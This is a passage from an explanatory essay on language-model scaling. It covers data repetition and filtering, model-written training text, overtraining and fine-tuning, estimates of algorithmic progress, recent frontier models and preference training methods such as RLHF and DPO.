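where *N* includes the embeddings. On the same text, a model ten times larger therefore pays about 12 times as much for each repeat. In further tests on a fixed body of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

In both studies, a second pass over the data is nearly as good as new text, but Chai and Xiong found that the value of further repetition falls faster. At 20 tokens per parameter, their repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones, on average, after about five epochs, compared with about 25 in Muennighoff's equation. At 300 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's figure rose to about ten epochs, so overtrained models seem to tolerate more repetition. Their newer study used much smaller models and a different optimiser,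 so it doesn't settle how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would behave.

### Ample compute and a fixed supply

If compute keeps growing and text does not, developers will eventually have more compute than they can use in the usual way. Chai and Xiong calculated how best to divide compute between model size and epochs (passes over the text) when the amount of text is fixed. At first, developers should increase both. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the loss reaches its minimum at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, and any further compute makes the model worse.

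That limit applies to one training recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for recipes that could use extra compute to improve models trained on only 200 million tokens. Ordinary training eventually overfitted, meaning that the model got better at predicting its training text but worse at predicting new text. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, prevented this. The best setting was 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. By extrapolating both methods, the researchers estimated that they could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data.

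The result is encouraging for the scaling hypothesis because compute can partly replace text. But this substitution depends on better methods, and 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of a modern training set.

Developers can also add text from another field. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on English.

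### Better text instead of more

Filtering discards tokens to improve the average quality of the rest, which would always hurt a model if only quantity mattered. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested filtering in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They first extracted 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. A Llama 3 model then scored a sample of pages for educational value, and the researchers trained a small classifier to score the rest in a similar way. They kept the best 1.3 trillion tokens, under a tenth of the total, as FineWeb-Edu.

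Models of the same size were then trained on 350 billion tokens from each version. Those trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model trained on C4 needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same MMLU score.

DataComp-LM, by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), set up a contest in filtering training text. Every entrant starts from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and uses the same training recipe, so only the choice of text differs. The organisers' best filter was a simple classifier that favoured pages resembling good answers to questions. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens that included this text, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute.

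Both experiments are strong evidence that quality matters, but the filters tend to select text that resembles the tests. A page about photosynthesis helps a model answer a science question more than a page of football gossip does, but the gossip may help with other tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that filtering was useful mainly on noisy collections.

Strict filtering also makes the shortage worse. A 15-trillion-token run on FineWeb-Edu alone would need between 11 and 12 epochs, far more than the four for which repeated text seems to work almost as well as new text. A developer with little compute needs few enough tokens to use only the best text, while one with a lot of compute must accept weaker pages, repeat the good ones, or create new text.

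### Text that models write

The best-known early case for creating training text was phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and explanations from the web, plus roughly 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, while StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%.

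The title "Textbooks Are All You Need" overstates the result. Phi-1 solved only 29% of the test problems before its final stage of training, which used less than 200 million tokens of exercises. These were short Python functions much like the test problems. When the researchers removed the exercises most similar to the test, the model still beat StarCoder, so copying can't explain the whole result, but phi-1 was a narrow model that had practised the kind of task it was tested on. It also depended on GPT-3.5, which had been trained on far more text.

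Developers now also use models to rewrite existing text. In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, a model trained for ten passes over a set of original articles correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in a test of facts. Accuracy was 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version of the same articles, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. Rewording seems to help a model learn the facts rather than the exact wording, but it adds no new facts and may introduce errors.

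Training each model on the previous model's output can be much more harmful. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on its output, and repeated the process. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

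The experiment shows what happens when each generation's output replaces almost all the human text. When a tenth of the original data was kept in each round, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that the decline stopped when they added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Developers also choose which model-written text to keep. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered automatically generated web pages out of V4's training data. Collapse is therefore a real risk when data is collected carelessly, but the risk is much smaller if developers keep the human text and check what they add.

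### Is a token always the same unit?

The number of training tokens, *D* in scaling laws, depends on the tokeniser as well as the text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a tokeniser that can merge several words into one token. The model's training data came to 12.5 trillion tokens, but would have come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers in the paper's comparison.

Published token totals may also count repeated data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the original tokens, the number of epochs and the resulting total for each source. Most developers publish only a total, which could come from either a large collection or a smaller one repeated several times.

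Changing the training target can change how much a model learns from each token. For most of the pre-training of *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta trained it to match the predictions of a larger model, Muse Spark. The smaller model was trained on the scores Muse Spark gave its 256 most likely candidates for the next token, rather than only on which token came next. These scores provide much more information per token, and Meta had already spent compute on the larger model to produce them.

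A token from filtered data counts the same as one from unfiltered data, but it affects loss and test scores differently. A rewritten token also depends on the computation of the model that wrote it. Token counts are therefore useful for calculating training compute but poor for comparing how much two developers' models had to learn from. If a laboratory halves its token count and still gets a better model, it may have found a better method, or it may have moved the compute into filtering and rewriting, which the 6*ND* rule doesn't count.

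### Does long pre-training make fine-tuning harder?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Springer and colleagues tested whether overtraining harms this step. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training, and fine-tuned each on the same data.

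More pre-training text kept improving the original models, but not the fine-tuned ones. After fine-tuning on conversations from Anthropic, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed at the level of a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues called this catastrophic overtraining.

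They traced it to the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their parameters. In a controlled experiment, they trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Longer training improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to such changes, and past some point the added sensitivity can outweigh the improvement.

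The name is more dramatic than the evidence from full-sized models. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, a ratio that few models in the table exceed. Springer and colleagues found no decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Nobody has shown whether the threshold depends on that ratio, on the total number of tokens, or on something else.

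*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes catastrophic overtraining more to the learning rate than to the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which reduces the loss. In SmolLM3, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered it. From that point, the model also forgot more during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

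In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models without ever lowering the learning rate. After pre-training, their 8-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.127 higher than the best conventionally trained model, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average. With 1 billion parameters, the gain was only 0.3 points. The advantage also held after an overtrained run of 2 trillion tokens.

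The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiment, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, and longer training still made the models more sensitive. But much of the harm seems avoidable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less damage when researchers switched gradually from the pre-training text to the instructions, or kept mixing in some of the old text. Roberts and colleagues also found that their small, overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, although these models were harder to fine-tune.

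These results qualify the claim that abilities improve as loss falls. OLMo-1B's loss and scores improved together before fine-tuning, but that pattern did not hold afterward. Yano's best fine-tuned models had higher loss before fine-tuning than the models they outperformed. A developer who chooses between two pre-trained models by loss alone may therefore pick the one that performs worse after fine-tuning.

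## How much of the gain in ability comes from scale?

Scaling laws predict loss, but people care about what a model can do. To credit scale with an ability, one has to show that the ability comes from lower loss, and that the loss fell because of more parameters, data or compute rather than better methods.

### Predicting test scores

In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues proposed a formula that turns loss into test results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give its general form as

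score = *a* × e^(*cL*) + *b*

where *L* is the loss, and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of small models. When *c* is negative, a model with a high loss scores about *b*, roughly what guessing would earn, and the score climbs more and more steeply as the loss falls. Gadre's team used such a formula to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over a set of tests, from runs that took a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI had already forecast GPT-4's success rate on some HumanEval programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

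An average score across tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task, because irregularities partly cancel out. Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre's data and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with lower loss, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied wildly or showed no trend.

Small choices in measurement could change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, scores went up and down in Gadre's experiments but rose steadily in another team's, which used more answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but later when they measured it on computer code.

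The 39% applies to fairly small models, and a test that every model in a study fails can't show a trend. In a related example from Lourie and colleagues, a reading test showed no trend among models with similar losses but a clearer one across a wider range of losses.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could forecast it by extending the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model's chance of getting a token right is the same for each token and independent of the others, its scores are:

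| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% barely changes the right-hand column, while raising it from 90% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. A measure that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress throughout.

Later work supports Schaeffer only in part. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a careful choice of measure removes some of the irregularity but not all. Schaeffer's explanation also helps forecasters more than users, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the program's usefulness can jump even if the model improves gradually.

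Loss predicts ability better than size or compute does, provided the training data stay the same. Lourie's 2026 paper cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design, settings or tokeniser. Tay and colleagues had found large differences between designs with equal loss, but they tested their models after further training, which can change the ranking. There is therefore good evidence that ability rises as loss falls for pre-trained models that share the same training text. This evidence doesn't justify comparing two companies' models by their losses, because the companies train on different text.

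### How researchers measure better methods

Algorithmic progress usually means the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result. If a 2020 training recipe takes 10²² FLOP to reach a given loss and a 2023 recipe takes 10²¹, methods have become ten times as compute-efficient.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia and newspaper text. They took the Chinchilla equation and let each parameter and token count for more each year, at a rate fitted to the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

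Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that Ho's estimate implies a total gain of 22,000-fold from better methods, while compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods would then account for about 38% of the combined growth and compute for 62%. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more.

Later estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote for Epoch AI in 2026, collects several, including one by Aaron Scher, one by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, and a second one by a team Ho led.

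| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold (with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Scher, 2025 (overall guess) | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2- to 40-fold |

One way to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls is to find models that reached about the same score at different dates and fit a line to their training compute over time. With few models, a single unusual pair can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with an estimated fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

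Ho's 2024 statistical approach makes better use of the data but assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. However, a laboratory that can afford more compute may also have better researchers, and it is hard to separate their effects on loss with a fitted equation. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as low as one ninth of Ho's estimate.

Ho's own best guess, now including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He finds the implication hard to believe, because tenfold a year would amount to almost a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look that different. He suggests that much of the progress came from better data, and that some methods save more compute at larger scales.

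### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its normalisation or its optimiser, and measured how much compute each newer version saved. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, brought a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixtures of experts still left the total below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

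They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one loss to 29-fold at a lower one, so its line was steeper. Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers took as the 2023 level, gave these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
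| Other changes | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might have brought only about a 20-fold gain. Progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas could therefore come mostly from two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

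The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating the trend to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Small models are also unusually sensitive to their settings. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs but acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve the LSTMs' scaling. Ho's total is also 6.5 times theirs, and data, tokenisers or many small inventions might account for the difference.

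### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show what dependence on scale would mean. Let *A* be the quality of the methods and *T* the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, so better methods help at any scale. The alternative is

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. If *A* and *T* both start at 10, doubling them gives:

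| | Compute 10 | Compute 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods 10** | 100 | 200 |
| **Methods 20** | 100 | 400 |

If compute doubles first, capability doubles, and better methods then double it again. If the methods improve first, capability stays the same until compute doubles, and then it quadruples. The total gain is fourfold either way, but the share attributed to compute depends on which improves first.

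One convention, the Shapley value, averages each factor's credit over every possible order of adding the factors. Here it attributes three-quarters of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to compute. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study of image recognition that used this convention and attributed 25–70% of progress to algorithms. The Shapley value divides the credit consistently, but it doesn't show what would have happened if compute had stopped growing.

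*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods that help small models instead. So even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, methods might still improve without more compute.

### Old compute with newer methods and data

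A more direct test is to hold compute at an old level and see how far newer methods and data go. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a publicly known model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

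Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but the gains don't seem to multiply. The researchers estimate a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold.

Even a 44-fold gain is small compared with the growth in compute. Training GPT-2 took around 10²¹ FLOP. Training Grok 4, the largest known run as of July 2026 according to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500,000 times as much. If a 15-fold gain also held for the largest models, compute would account for about 83% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

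However, methods and data may bring different gains at that size. Patel and Han think filtering helps small models most, because a large model can also learn from weaker text. They also think better recipes helped mainly in ways other than efficiency. Many changes to the model kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments can't reveal. They did not test text written by models or collected from experts, though developers now use both widely.

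One comparison at a larger scale suggests a bigger role for methods and data. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that, according to Epoch AI, did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same amount of training compute. Epoch calculates that this implies progress of 2- to 5-fold a year. But if developers train a small model on text from a larger one, the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example of such copying, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of BERT's training compute, but developers had to train BERT first.

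### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used about ten times as much pre-training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, but many users were disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). GPT-5, released six months later, did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks and, by Epoch's estimate, took less training compute.

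Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason before answering then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

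If the estimate is right, a company can build a better model with a smaller training run. GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. The biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly the best. This is strong evidence that the ranking of models depends on more than the size of the final training run.

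GPT-5 seems to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but this is weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working, because OpenAI also changed the post-training. To isolate the effect of size, one would need to give GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 and compare the two. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps the data to do that before losing customers to rivals. GPT-5 also may not have taken less compute to develop overall, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion.

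*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that GPT-4.5's gains looked small mainly because OpenAI had released so many improved models since GPT-4. The paper uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as this trend predicted, or better. The comparison is useful, but it extrapolates well beyond the largest Llama model and assumes that Meta's trend also fits a model that OpenAI trained on different data.

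### The largest models of 2026

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once post-training had caught up, and the little that is known about 2026 suggests that it did. *GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-5.5 "a new pre-train". In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

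Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the most discussed case. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it decided against a general release because of a "large increase in capabilities". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what was probably the later Mythos 5. These figures, neither of which comes from Anthropic, are about 50 to 65 times the estimate for GPT-4.

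Even if Greenblatt is right, size may not explain the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which reports his guess, notes that 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would predict. A training run that is on trend can't by itself explain an improvement well above trend. But Anthropic's earlier models may have been below the compute trend, which would make Mythos an unusually large step for the company. Leaked descriptions of a new class of model, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, fit that possibility.

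### The sceptics' case

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known version of the case against scaling in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that another age of research was beginning. He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. His main reason was that models generalise poorly, which would explain why they do well on tests and then disappoint in practical work. He added afterwards that scaling would continue to bring improvements but something important would still be missing. His company is betting on new research, which gives him an interest in this view, though he also helped to start the age of scaling.

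The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that size is a poor guide to performance, because recent models with a few billion parameters often beat models from 2022 or 2023 that had more than a hundred billion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, arguing that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding and that larger models were not gaining real comprehension.

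The strongest evidence against Marcus's claim of a wall comes from later results. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives Astra 166 points on its index of general capability, the highest score so far, although Astra still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Such scores can't establish whether a model comprehends.

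Hooker's examples, like Meta's early LLaMA models, are stronger evidence against the importance of parameter count than against the importance of total compute. By the 6*ND* rule, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as training GPT-3.

Sutskever's position is harder to test because he never predicted that progress would stop. The most relevant recent result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles designed to measure how well a system adapts to new situations. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that score with software features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, and 62.7% with its own standard software. Both scores show much better generalisation than Sutskever's description suggests, at least on puzzles. But the 37-point difference comes from the software around the model,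 not from a larger training run.

Defenders of pre-training also make an economic argument. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and the developer pays for all of them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that a larger, better pre-trained model will eventually be cheaper because it needs fewer tokens to reach the same answer. Better pre-training also improves a model in many fields at once, whereas reinforcement learning may need separate tasks for each field. On this view, companies neglected pre-training because post-training was the better investment, and they will return to pre-training as post-training gets more expensive.

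### The conditions for smooth scaling

In August 2026 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that smooth returns to scale appear only after developers have removed several bottlenecks. They need:

1. a training objective that a model can't satisfy by a shortcut and that always leaves more to learn;
2. text with patterns at every level of difficulty, repeated in enough different forms for the model to learn them;
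3. a design that can represent those patterns and stays numerically stable as it grows;
4. an optimiser that keeps lowering the loss;
5. hardware and software that can carry out the run.

If any one of these is missing, a bigger model may do no better, or even do worse. Millidge gives the example of a bug that leaks a trace of the next token into the model's input. A small model may lack the capacity to exploit the leak, so its training looks normal. A large model learns to use it and then fails when it has to generate its own text. He thinks such obstacles explain why researchers took so long to discover scaling, even though anyone could have tried making a model bigger.

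Ideas and scale are then complements, much as in the formula with min(*A*, *T*). Residual connections and the Adam optimiser may save little compute in a small model, but without them or something similar, developers could not make good use of a thousand times more compute.

Millidge also thinks that the training data imposes a limit that loss curves don't show. Early in training, getting better at predicting web pages also makes a model better at mathematics, because the web contains some mathematics. Later the link weakens, since advanced proofs make up a tiny share of the text and a model can keep lowering its loss by learning more about celebrities and forum posts. Training on text closer to the desired skill lets a much smaller model learn it. He concludes that scaling in the style of Kaplan and Chinchilla played a relatively small part in AI's dramatic progress.

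He presents this as a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. His conditions make sense of many past failures, but like Amodei's seven factors they are hard to refute, because one can always blame a flat curve on an undiscovered bottleneck. A fair test would require naming the bottleneck in advance and predicting how removing it will change the curve.

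## What is preference data, and how much of it exists?

After pre-training, a model continues text, which isn't always what its user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments instead of a story. This was a plausible continuation, because assignments often come in lists. Developers use preference pairs to train models towards the answers people want.

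### From prompt to label

Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter to a colleague. A developer could turn the request into a preference pair in these steps:

1. The model writes two letters. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta took the two answers from different versions of the model and varied the randomness, to get more diverse pairs.
2. A rater reads both letters and picks one. Meta's raters also said how much better it was, on a scale of four levels.
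3. The developer drops doubtful cases. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic left out comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference, and gave all the others equal weight.
4. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen letter and the rejected letter.

The chosen letter may still be poor. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on the subject, that the letter only has to be better than the alternative.

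### The Bradley-Terry formula

To train on such choices, developers usually assume that every answer has a score, *r*, and that the difference between two scores sets the odds of a rater's choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If letter A scores 2.0 and letter B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable, using the same kind of loss as in pre-training. Here the loss is 0.29 bits if the rater chose A and 2.45 bits if the rater chose B. Equal scores give a loss of 1 bit either way, the same as guessing.

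Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score means little except in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The formula also assumes a single scale of quality. If half the raters strongly prefer a plain letter and the other half strongly prefer an ornate one, the best fit gives both letters the same score, just as it would if no rater could tell them apart.

### Reward models and DPO

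In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces one score instead of a probability for every token. Once developers have trained it on the pairs, the language model under training, called the policy, writes new answers to new prompts, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to label these new answers. The procedure maximises the average of

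*r*(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability the policy gives an answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the objective above: the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

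*r*(answer) = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy's probabilities. Developers can then train the policy directly on the stored pairs.

With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of letter A and halving that of letter B gives a score difference of only 0.14, or a 53% chance that A is preferred. To reach 82%, the ratio of the two probabilities must change by a factor of about 3 million. A letter's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each letter has 100 tokens, raising A's token probabilities by about 8% and lowering B's by about 7% is enough.

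DPO is simpler and takes less compute because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. It learns only from the answers in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as or better than the usual method at controlling sentiment, summarising and simple dialogue, but they tested it on models of at most 6 billion parameters.

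### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues gave the founding demonstration of RLHF for general instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained versions of GPT-3 in three stages, using these datasets:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | about 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
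| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompt |

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

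For the largest model, fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together, the two later stages used less than 2% as much compute as pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that these figures leave out the cost of the human labels.

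The comparison seems fair in its choice of raters and prompts. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The results changed little on prompts that users had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT is strong evidence that training a model for the right objective can improve its answers more than making it over 100 times larger. It is much weaker evidence against the scaling hypothesis as a claim about ability, because raters judged which answers they liked. Preference training lowered GPT-3's scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, though mixing pre-training text back in reversed most of that loss. InstructGPT also started from pre-trained models, and Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from the wide knowledge and abilities a model already has.

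The study doesn't show that performance improves with more preference data, either. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare policies trained on different numbers of rankings, and part of the improvement came from the demonstrations.

### How many pairs are there?

Public datasets range from a few thousand pairs to 40 million, but the largest ones contain few human judgements made for the purpose. Three other sources of labels are common:

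- **Website visitors.** On the site that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one.
- **Forum votes.** If two replies to the same question have different numbers of votes, a developer can treat the more popular one as the chosen answer.
- **AI models.** For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model judge which answers were less harmful, guided by written principles.

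| Who judged | Dataset | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Anthropic, helpful and harmless (2022) | about 162,000 |
| Hired raters | Meta's own data for Llama 2 (2023) | 1.42 million |
| Hired specialists and generalists | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 |
| Website visitors | Chatbot Arena, votes up to January 2024 | about 240,000 |
| Website visitors | Arena, later public release | about 140,000 |
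| Forum users | StackExchange pairs used for Llama 2 | 1.04 million |
| Forum users | WorldPM (2025) | 15 million |
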